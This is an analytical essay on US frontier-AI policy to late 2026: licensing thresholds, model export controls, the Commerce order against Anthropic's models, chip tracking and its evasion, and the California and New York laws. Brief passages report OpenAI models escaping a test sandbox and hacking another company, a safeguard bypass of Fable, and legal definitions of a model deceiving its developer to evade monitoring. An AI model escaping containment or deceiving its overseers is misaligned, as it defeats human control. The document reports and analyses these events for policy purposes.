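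Congress won't do that. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and every bill it has not passed by then will lapse, including the 2025 evaluation bill. Sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills in the next Congress, which Democrats will control. That should help three proposals whose sponsors are nearly all Democrats, but Trump would still have to agree unless both chambers could override a veto.

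### Large companies, small developers and open models

Opponents of licensing have long argued that it protects the companies it is supposed to restrain. A large company can spread the cost of lawyers, tests and delays over billions of dollars in sales, but a new competitor can't. OpenAI's support for licenses in 2023, when it was the market leader, made this easy to believe. Open models are a particular concern, because a volunteer project or a university that publishes its weights has no sales to pay for compliance. Supporters reply that high thresholds exempt small developers. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor of the July FRONTIER bill, said in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that the bill focuses only on the handful of companies developing the most advanced models.

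The Blumenthal–Hawley framework of 2023, as worded, would have required a ten-person firm that sold facial recognition software to get a license, however little computing power the firm used.

A threshold of 10^26 operations is much better at exempting small developers who train a model from scratch. At the illustrative price of $2 an hour used earlier, a training run of that size costs about $440 million on A100 chips, or almost $150 million on chips three times as fast at the same price, which is more than any small developer spends. But the cost falls as chips improve, and under the 2025 evaluation bill the Energy Department could change the definition only if Congress passed a resolution approving the change. A threshold that exempts small companies today might therefore cover some of them later.

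The same bill poses a more immediate problem for small developers. It covers anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" a system above the threshold for use in commerce, but it doesn't define a substantial modification. A startup could therefore count as a developer if it downloads an open model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, fine-tunes it with less than 1 percent of the original compute, and sells access to the result. It would then have to join the federal program, and it couldn't provide the original training data if officials asked for it. The minimum fine of $1 million a day would equal a year's revenue in five days for a company with $5 million in annual revenue, compared with 500 days for a company with $500 million.

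The threshold therefore exempts small developers only if they avoid large models, including other developers' open models. Exempting companies that only modify a model would solve much of this problem, but it would also let a company remove a model's safeguards and release the result untested.

Obernolte and Trahan's June draft used a revenue threshold instead. According to ArcaMax, it would have required a public safety framework from frontier developers whose gross revenue had exceeded $500 million in the previous year. That would exempt a startup that fine-tunes open models, but also a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and nothing yet to sell, which might build a model as dangerous as anyone's. The July bill handles this better by giving every frontier developer some duties and the largest ones the most. Under those terms, Franklin's defense is mostly right, because independent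 verification, the expensive part, applies only to very large developers.

The June 2026 order does badly on the same test. Its threshold is classified and doesn't exempt small developers, who can find out whether a model is covered only by asking the government. But few small companies are likely to have a model with hacking abilities near the frontier. The greater danger to competition, which Conner describes, is that officials who approve models one at a time could favor one large company over another.

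The behavior of large companies also gives the objection only partial support. If licensing were good for them, they should want it. But in October 2026, Anthropic was circulating its own draft bill to lawmakers. Hashim, in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026), judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might even make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. That looks more like a company trying to avoid a strict regulator than one hoping to be protected by it, although a weak federal law can protect established companies too.

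A high compute threshold resolves fewer of the concerns about open models. The 2025 evaluation bill includes the release of an open-source system among the acts it regulates. There is a reason to be stricter with open releases, because a company can switch off access to a model on its own servers but can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, so a test before release is the regulator's last chance to act. A cautious regulator would therefore probably demand more evidence from an open developer than from a closed one, even if both had used the same amount of compute. The tiers in the 2024 Romney framework at least allowed for open release of models that posed little risk. Any such rule would also face legal trouble. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) finds that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a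 narrow path to regulating open weights.

The current administration has avoided the problem by leaving open models out of its framework. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) notes that this leaves the security concerns about Chinese models unresolved, and quotes a lobbyist who says the framework was never the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen, two advanced open models from China. An American license would also have trouble reaching these models. It could bind an American company that modified or sold one, but the laboratory that published the weights would be outside the country, and anyone who had already downloaded the weights would still have them.

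## Export controls on models, and the tracking of chips

A government that wants to limit who has a model must control the model file or the hardware before the weights spread. Four of Muehlhauser's ideas take this approach: export controls on models (idea 1), security features on chips (idea 2), chip tracking and cluster licenses (idea 3), and rapid shutdown (idea 12).

Since January 2025 the federal government has written and then abandoned an export control on model weights, imposed a much broader one on a single company for less than three weeks, and moved close to requiring location checks on chips. Officials acted mainly to keep technology from China and to prevent hacking, reasons that only partly overlap with Muehlhauser's.

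### What counts as exporting a model

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a list of controlled goods, software and technology. A company needs a license to send a listed item to certain countries unless an exception applies. The bureau also announces how it will treat applications. Under a "presumption of denial", for example, officials will normally refuse them.

Under US law, "export" includes emailing a controlled file abroad and releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, which the regulations call a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Model weights fit these rules fairly well, because a copy of the file is a copy of the model. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls them the cleanest fit for export control law. But if a company keeps its weights secret, its customers never receive the file,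 so a control on weights hardly affects them. The control mainly determines where the company may store copies and which of its employees may handle them.

Export controls are harder to enforce on models than on physical goods such as chips, because a copied file can cross a border without passing through customs. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, since officials monitor exported goods by checking inventories of serial numbers. This is too strong for the companies that build frontier models, which are few, easy to find and already eager to keep their weights from competitors. But the argument does hold for theft, because a licensing rule doesn't stop someone who steals the weights. A control on exporting weights therefore needs something like idea 5, the security requirements, to go with it.

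Export controls are harder to apply to access over the internet. When a customer in Toronto uses an American model through an API, the weights stay on the company's server, so it isn't obvious that the company has exported anything except the answers. Yet the customer may be able to do as much harm with the answers as with the weights, and can also use the answers to train another model. Muehlhauser wanted to restrict API access "in some ways" because of the training risk, but didn't specify how. The restrictions could range from a cap on questions per customer to a ban on foreign customers.

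### The diffusion rule of January 2025

On January 13, 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration released the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the diffusion rule. The administration wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails" and to keep adversaries from misusing the most advanced systems (White House, 2025).

The rule put model weights on the control list. According to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), a law firm's analysis, it covered closed models (those with unpublished weights) trained with 10^26 operations or more. A company would need a license to send such weights to any country. An exception let companies from the United States and 18 allies store the weights without a license in most of the world if the facility met security standards. For companies from anywhere else, the bureau would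 start from a presumption that the license should be denied. The bureau also claimed authority over closed models that foreigners trained abroad using chips that depended on American technology, as nearly all advanced chips do. Gibson Dunn doubted that all foreign developers would learn of this claim or comply with it.

The rule exempted open models, and better open models also raised the threshold for closed ones. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model. If matching the best open model took 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 could be exported freely, even though it was above the original threshold. Restricting a closed model makes little sense when anyone can download one that is as good. But the exemption also meant that a Chinese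 laboratory could free American models from export controls by publishing a good enough model of its own.

The exemption settled the question Cowen had asked Muehlhauser about open-source models, at least for this rule. Oddly, it meant that a developer that could not send its weights to one company in Brazil could have published them for everyone, including everyone in Brazil.

The rule allowed API access. In its guidelines for approved data center operators, the bureau said it would prohibit such access only if the government imposed equivalent restrictions on computing inside the United States.

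The guidelines also dealt with theft. Operators had to limit how fast data could leave through each interface that gave access to the weights. If the permitted rate was high enough for someone to extract the weights within six months, the interface had to be a narrow, closely reviewed API. For weights that fill one terabyte, a size chosen for illustration, the dividing line is

10^12 bytes ÷ (1.58 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 63,000 bytes per second,

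which is about a two-hundredth of the speed of a 100-megabit home internet connection. Almost any useful interface would exceed that, so nearly all access to the weights would have had to go through a reviewed API.

### Limits on chips, and the rule's withdrawal

Most of the diffusion rule concerned exports of chips, a subject Muehlhauser had deliberately left off his list. Buyers in the 18 allied countries faced almost no limits, while China and other countries under US arms embargoes remained cut off. The bureau capped each remaining country at 790 million units of "total processing performance" for 2025 to 2027. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. The White House put the cap at about 50,000 advanced chips, which works out to 15,800 units per chip, or roughly 988 trillion operations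 per second on 16-bit numbers.

Was that low enough to prevent a country from training a frontier model? All 50,000 chips in one cluster could perform about 4.9 × 10^19 operations per second at their peak. They would need

10^26 ÷ (4.9 × 10^19) ≈ 2 × 10^6 seconds,

or a little over 23 days, to reach the rule's own threshold for weights. At 40 percent of peak, the run would take about two months. So the cap alone wouldn't have prevented it, and the bureau also relied on conditions. Approved data center operators, who could buy far more chips than the cap allowed, had to agree not to train controlled models outside the United States and the 18 allies without permission.

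The same operators would have had to report the number and type of their chips twice a year, and account for any they had lost, broken, moved or resold. An operator seeking approval for one country would also have had to explain how it could show that its chips were still there, and the rule suggested measuring "ping times to nearby secure servers". This was a partial version of the tracking in idea 3, done through approved operators.

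None of the rule took practical effect. Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of it. On May 13 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, and Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the bureau, told officials not to enforce it, as Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports. The department said the rule "would have stifled American innovation". Chip companies and several friendly governments had also protested against it.

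The announcement did not formally repeal the rule, however. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) dates the formal rescission, including the removal of the control on weights, to November 19, 2026. Rozenshtein is therefore wrong that Trump rescinded the rule immediately on returning to office. For a year and a half after the announcement, the rule stayed in the regulations, though the government had promised not to enforce it. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General in November 2025 to determine the announcement's legal status. The control on weights was therefore still formally in place when the department decided, in June 2026, to keep two American models from foreigners.

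### The order to Anthropic in June 2026

On June 12 at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could have access to the company's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so by midnight it had disabled both models for everyone.

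The government and Anthropic disagreed about the reason. On the government's account, which Rozenshtein takes from the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, a trusted partner of both, reportedly Amazon, had shown how to bypass Fable's safeguards. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said the bypass gave users a working cyberweapon. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a much smaller problem, in which the model was asked to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It said the demonstration Anthropic reviewed had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

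The government eased the controls in stages. On June 26 Lutnick let selected American organizations use Mythos, and exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's. On June 30 he lifted the controls on both models. The German broadcaster DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that he did so after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and address them. Fable was back on sale worldwide on July 1. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the two weeks ensuring the model's "alignment" with American interests. This leaves it unclear what, if anything, had changed in the model.

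A single department had withdrawn a product that Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people could use. Kessler told a House committee in July that no other agencies had reviewed the action and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company that it needs a license for a certain export. The requirement applies immediately, without public notice or comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the department has often sent such letters to exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment about particular customers in China, but calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

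The letter cited two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and a separate regulation covers exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's analysis, accepts that models with reported hacking abilities could plausibly interest those services. But it finds no precedent for using these grounds to require licenses for every foreigner in every country.

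It is also unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security had told companies that letting a foreigner use software over the internet was not an export if they transferred no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to give the bureau power over remote access, and the law firm Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that the bureau didn't already have that power.

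A deemed export requires a "release" of technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the department could reply that access amounts to release because customers can distill the model. The essay counters that engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the finished program, yet the regulations don't treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The analogy is legally sound but perhaps weaker technically, since distillation can work with very few of the model's answers.

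Rozenshtein suggests a different argument, that some of a model's answers could be controlled technology, for instance if they contain information needed to develop hacking tools. That argument would justify controls on dangerous answers more easily than a ban on the whole model, but the letter named the models. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23. The department lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never rule on the question.

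The department did not use the control on weights that was still in the regulations, partly because it had promised not to enforce it. More importantly, the control would have been useless for this purpose, because it covered the weights file and expressly excluded API access.

The table compares the two actions with Muehlhauser's proposal.

| | Idea 1, April 2023 | Diffusion rule, January 2025 | Letter to Anthropic, June 2026 |
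|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Frontier models, by capability or training compute | Closed weights from 10^26 operations, if ahead of the best open model | Two named models |
| Who needs permission to receive it | Anyone abroad | Mainly companies from outside the US and 18 allies | Every foreign person, including those in the US |
| API access | Restricted "in some ways" | Allowed | Covered |
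| Main purpose | Limit the spread of the most dangerous models | Keep frontier models and their training out of adversaries' hands | Prevent misuse of hacking abilities |
| Form | Not specified | Published rule with exceptions | Letter to one company |

The diffusion rule is recognizably a version of idea 1, with milder limits on access and much better terms for allies. The June letter relied on the same kind of law as idea 1 but otherwise had little in common with it. Muehlhauser wanted to control in advance who could obtain a class of models, whereas Lutnick in effect recalled a product already on the market because somebody had found a way around its safeguards. Restricting foreigners is a strange remedy for that, since an American criminal can use the same bypass. The letter protected against misuse by Americans only incidentally, because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreign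 users.

The list also seems unlikely to have influenced the letter. The officials who sent the letter had stopped enforcing the Biden rule that resembled the list, and they were already in a separate dispute with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a supply chain risk. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

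### Ways to track a chip

Unlike model weights, which are easy to copy, a chip can be in only one place. Governments have several ways to locate advanced chips, but a determined owner can partly defeat each of them.

The simplest way to track chips is a register. The maker records each chip's serial number, every sale updates the entry, and inspectors visit to check a random sample. If a data center should have 10,000 chips and 5 percent are missing, inspectors who check 60 have a better than 95 percent chance of noticing (1 − 0.95^60). If only 0.5 percent are missing, the chance falls to about 26 percent, so a smuggler who takes a few at a time may go unnoticed. Smugglers can also buy through a shell company that closes before anyone visits, or fill the racks with other machines on the day of the visit. A label on the case is weak evidence of what is inside unless the chip can identify itself.

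Location checks by signal delay remove some of the need to visit. A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the server measures the time. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so each millisecond of the round trip allows at most 100 kilometers of distance:

maximum distance ≈ 100 km × round-trip time in milliseconds.

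A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds is no more than about 500 kilometers away. It can't be in Shanghai, roughly 3,800 kilometers away, because the reply from there would take at least 38 milliseconds. The chip's owner can delay a reply, which makes the chip look farther away than it is, but can't make the reply arrive sooner than physics permits.

The weak point is the chip's key, because someone who extracts it can put it in an ordinary computer near the server and move the chip anywhere. An owner can also disconnect the chip, and somebody then has to decide whether it was smuggled or has a network fault. Slow networks make chips seem farther away than they are, so the system needs many trusted servers. The method is also too imprecise to show which side of a nearby border a chip is on. A reply within two milliseconds from a chip supposedly in Hanoi would be consistent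 with a location in southern China.

Idea 2 goes further, adding functions that control what a chip does. Muehlhauser noted that updates to firmware, the software built into a device, could add many of these functions to chips already in use. For example, a chip might run only while it held a digitally signed permit that expired every few months, so a smuggled chip would eventually stop working. But an owner can refuse the update, reinstall an older version or find a bug. Muehlhauser thought some features would resist tampering better if manufacturers built them into the silicon. That makes an attack harder, although a government with a good laboratory and physical possession of the chip may still succeed, and these features can't be added to chips already sold.

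He also mentioned limits on how fast chips exchange data, which would make them less useful in large clusters. Developers could respond with training methods that need less communication between chips. Remote shutdown, though meant as a security feature, would itself be a target, because anyone who broke into the system could switch off other people's data centers.

A location check exposes much less about a customer than the surveillance Cowen feared, because it reveals only where a chip is, not what it computes. It can't detect a Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia over the internet, because the chips are still where they should be.

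### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of advanced chips to China. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, the bill as drafted would require a way to verify chips' locations through inspections, statements by companies, or signals from the chips themselves. These methods differ greatly in strength, and if a company's own statement is enough, the requirement would do little to stop a buyer who is willing to lie.

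The sponsors said from the start that the tracking technology existed. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia and AMD, replied in March 2026 that the requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, recalled Nvidia's representatives telling him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about it.

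Foster has a stake in the issue, but his account is believable, since signed replies and clocks are ordinary technology. The association's description of the feature as "untested" is harder to dismiss. Even if Nvidia built it, smugglers could still defeat it, and nobody will know how easily until smugglers have tried on a large scale.

Both sides have money at stake. The Russian state agency Sputnik (2026), relaying NBC, reported in June that three companies, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, had written to congressional leaders in support of the bill. The companies, whose letter acknowledged that they develop location technology, argued that reliable verification would speed up export approvals and so increase chip sales. Opponents, including the association, feared that the bill would reduce American companies' exports. There is little doubt that smuggling occurs. In March 2026 the Justice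 Department charged three people with illegally sending China $2.5 billion worth of American servers and AI technology.

By mid-November the bill was one of three on chip security that senators were considering for the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On December 3 Senator Tim Scott, chairman of the Banking Committee, agreed to attach three chip-export bills to it. Faisal (2026) writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that his was the last approval needed. The main bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and equivalent chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act is probably another, in which case Congress could require location checks within weeks.

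That would be the closest Congress has come to the tracking in idea 3, and to idea 2 if regulators require the chips to send signals. Open Philanthropy had funded a little research on such hardware features, but the sponsors want to stop smuggling. Muehlhauser also wanted the government to know about dangerous concentrations of chips, wherever they were and whoever owned them.

### Licenses for clusters

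Biden's 2023 order required owners of the largest computing clusters to report them, but that requirement ended with the order. The remote-access rule of November 2026 is the closest the government has come since then to licensing clusters. It is aimed at the remote rental of chips, which location checks can't detect.

Under the rule, an exporter needs a license if it knows that its chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China or another embargoed country. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. That is about 760 chips, at the 15,800 units per chip implied by the diffusion rule's cap. Together they could perform about 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second, less than a hundredth of the reporting threshold in Biden's order. At that peak speed, they would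 need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations. The rule therefore applies to clusters far too small to train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

The bureau anticipated some obvious evasions. Data centers that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the license requirement by dividing its chips among several buildings. An operator also needs a license if its data center takes on Chinese customers after the chips have arrived. Operators that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days from November 19 to get a license, or face possible restrictions on future exports. The rule also requires licenses for chip exports to five more countries where officials saw a risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

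In its announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. *Commerce department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. Whether a license is required depends on the customer. An American company doesn't need one to assemble 100,000 chips in the United States and train its own model, although Muehlhauser most wanted the government to approve that kind of cluster in advance. The hardware monitoring proposed in the 2025 evaluation bill might cover such clusters.

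### Power cutoffs

The diffusion rule might have brought in a form of idea 12 almost unnoticed. It required approved data centers to meet NIST 800-53, a federal catalog of security controls, at the level for the most sensitive unclassified systems. That level includes an emergency power shutoff that authorized staff can reach. Muehlhauser had suggested a switch that was off the network, but this control is a general provision for computer rooms and doesn't require that. The government stopped enforcing the rule eight months before the January 2026 deadline for this part of it.

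More recent federal proposals rely on legal orders, such as the emergency orders in the draft SAFE AI Act. In SB 1047, a 2024 bill, California's legislature had tried to make developers build in a means of shutdown.

Anthropic withdrew both models from every customer less than seven hours after receiving the June letter, which showed how fast a legal order can work. Rozenshtein calls the practical effect a "global kill switch". But the company still had the weights and the chips, and could have kept running the models internally with American staff. The shutdown also depended on people who received the letter, agreed to obey it and still controlled their own systems, while a manual switch is meant for an emergency in which they have lost that control.

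## State laws: security, audits and incident reporting in California and New York

Congress has passed no general law on frontier models, but several states have. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York followed with the RAISE Act in December. Illinois had a similar law by October 2026, according to the American Enterprise Institute's report *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The three laws deal with security, testing and incident reporting, the subjects of ideas 5, 6 and 10 on Muehlhauser's list. California's legislature had passed a much stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

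States could never have enacted some of the ideas on the list, because the federal government controls exports and only Congress can exempt companies from federal antitrust law. But states have always regulated dangerous products, and OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in California. A developer usually sells the same model everywhere, so one large state's rules can affect customers in all the others. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) describes New York and California as setting de facto national rules while Congress struggles to agree on any. Majorities were also easier to find in state legislatures than in Congress. California's SB 1047 passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

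### What SB 1047 would have required

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The version that passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in rented computing power. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model became responsible for it as a developer only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million.

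The cost condition would have kept the threshold from reaching smaller companies as chips got cheaper. At the earlier estimate of about $440 million for 10^26 operations, the number of operations would have decided which models were covered. If that cost had fallen below $100 million, the dollar condition would have decided instead. From 2027 on, a state agency could have changed the number of operations but not the dollar figure, which would have risen only with inflation.

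Most of the duties would have begun before training. A developer would have needed reasonable cybersecurity, including against sophisticated and well-funded attackers, and a written safety protocol describing how it would test the model. Before releasing the model, or using it internally for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, at least $500 million in damage from certain cyberattacks or crimes by a poorly supervised model, and other comparably grave harms. The developer would also have had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

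From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked every year whether the developer was complying. The auditor would have examined the company's procedures, whereas Muehlhauser's idea 6 also called for independent auditors to test the models themselves.

The developer also had to be able to shut down training and every copy of the model under its control. Published weights running on other people's machines were therefore exempt from the shutdown requirement. But the developer still had to consider, before publishing them, what others might turn the model into. (Read literally, the bill's list of covered derivatives left out copies that somebody had fine-tuned for less than $10 million. That looks like a drafting mistake, because cheap fine-tuning is a common way to remove a model's safeguards.)

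Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer who rented enough computing power to train a covered model. They would also have had to record the customer's business purpose, means of payment and IP addresses, ask whether the customer meant to train such a model, and keep the ability to shut off the rented computers. Unlike the checks in Biden's executive order, these would have applied to Americans too. But the legislature took the order's definition of a cluster almost unchanged, so customers could still have avoided the checks by renting a smaller cluster for longer.

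The state's attorney general could have sued for damages and court orders. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones.

The table compares the bill with the April 2023 list and with SB 53, the law that Newsom signed a year after the veto.

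| SB 1047 | Idea on the list | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity in place before training | 5 | Company describes its own practices for unreleased weights and must follow them |
| Tests before release or wider internal use | 6 | Company publishes and follows its own method of assessing risk |
| Yearly outside audit | 6, in part | Company describes its approach to using outside assessors |
| No release if the risk is unreasonable | No direct match | Dropped |
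| Reports of harms and close calls within 72 hours | 10 | Narrower definition, 15 days |
| Damages, and penalties based on training cost | 11 | Penalty of up to $1 million |
| Means of full shutdown | 12 | Dropped |
| Customer checks at large clusters | None, though related to 3 | Dropped |

SB 1047 matched the list more closely than anything Congress has passed, but it had no equivalent of idea 4, because no official had to approve a model. The legislature drew more obviously on the executive order, from which it took the thresholds for models and clusters.

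### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, he objected that the bill focused only on the largest and most expensive models, and so "could give the public a false sense of security". Eight of California's members of Congress had already written to him calling the bill's concerns "hypothetical", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. OpenAI's leaders also opposed the bill.

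The governor's objection about size had some merit, since a rule based on training compute will miss some dangerous models. But SB 53, which he signed, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, and most of its duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. If focusing on the biggest developers gives false security, SB 53 has the same fault. A transparency law may mislead the public less because it promises less safety, but that would support weaker duties rather than covering more models.

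Wiener replied in September 2026 that events had proved him right. He told Mission Local that critics had dismissed the dangers as science fiction. He believed SB 1047 would have covered an incident that summer in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked another company. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the bill would have required audits and more measures against such losses of control. Newsom's spokesperson answered that the governor had signed SB 53, which was designed to be updated as threats changed. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, said they didn't regret opposing it, and Khanna still thought federal regulation would be better.

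Calvin's argument about prevention is harder to assess than Wiener's about coverage. An auditor who checked OpenAI's procedures in early 2026 might have objected to how it isolated its tests, but the models got out through a software flaw that nobody knew about.

### What SB 53 requires

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts on frontier AI. In July 2025, Wiener expanded SB 53 based on their recommendations (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). The bill's sponsors were Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, according to a California Legislature analysis. Open Philanthropy's leaders, Berger and Oehlsen, later praised the bill.

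The approach is "trust but verify". Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, explain that the state lets companies design their own safety practices, makes them disclose the evidence, and gives officials ways to check it. (Two of the report's thirteen writers have since joined Coefficient Giving, and one has joined the California agency that receives the incident reports.)

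The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. A company is a frontier developer only if it used, or intends to use, that much computing power itself, so a startup that adapts an open model with a little extra training is exempt. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

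Large developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, secure unreleased weights, use outside assessors and respond to incidents. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state a summary of any risk assessments of models they use internally. Smaller frontier developers only have to provide a basic description of each model and report incidents.

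This lets the state punish companies that break their promises, but gives it little control over what they promise, so a company can set itself a low standard and meet it. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that the quarterly summaries could become a formality unless officials analyze them and share what they learn. The think tank also expects the compute threshold to go out of date. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes each year from 2027, but, unlike the agency in SB 1047, it can't make them itself.

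Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that technology industry lobbying weakened SB 53 and that late amendments removed safety and liability provisions. In a later article, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell found that late changes had also narrowed whistleblower protections. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. SB 1047 would have covered all employees, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on those risks. Under SB 53, an engineer outside the safety team who notices something alarming must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

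### New York's version

New York's legislature first passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act than the one that became final. It would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before releasing a model and review them every year, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing the bill in December 2025. She signed the final text on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says that the final maximum penalties are $1 million and $3 million, and that the requirements for frameworks and transparency reports are identical to California's.

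The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, also uses California's definition of a "critical safety incident". Under both laws it means one of four things:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them without authorization, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes true, meaning that a frontier model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, by helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or evading control;
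- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The two laws differ mainly in how they handle the reports.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
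| Who must report | Any frontier developer | Any frontier developer |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that an incident occurred |
| If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to police or another suitable authority | The same |
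| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records law; officials may pass reports to other government bodies | The same |
| Public information | Anonymized yearly summary, from 2027 | Anonymized yearly summary, from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |

In both states, only large developers face these penalties. A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue must report an incident, but the attorney general can't use these provisions to fine it for failing to report.

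New York also has a registration rule that California lacks. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a statement of its owners, addresses and contacts and paid its share of the office's costs. The statement contains nothing about the model's safety for an official to judge, although the requirement resembles a license. The office is probably the more important addition, since it can write rules and is funded by developers' fees. The bill's supporters stress both points in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*.

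### Stolen weights and an escaped model

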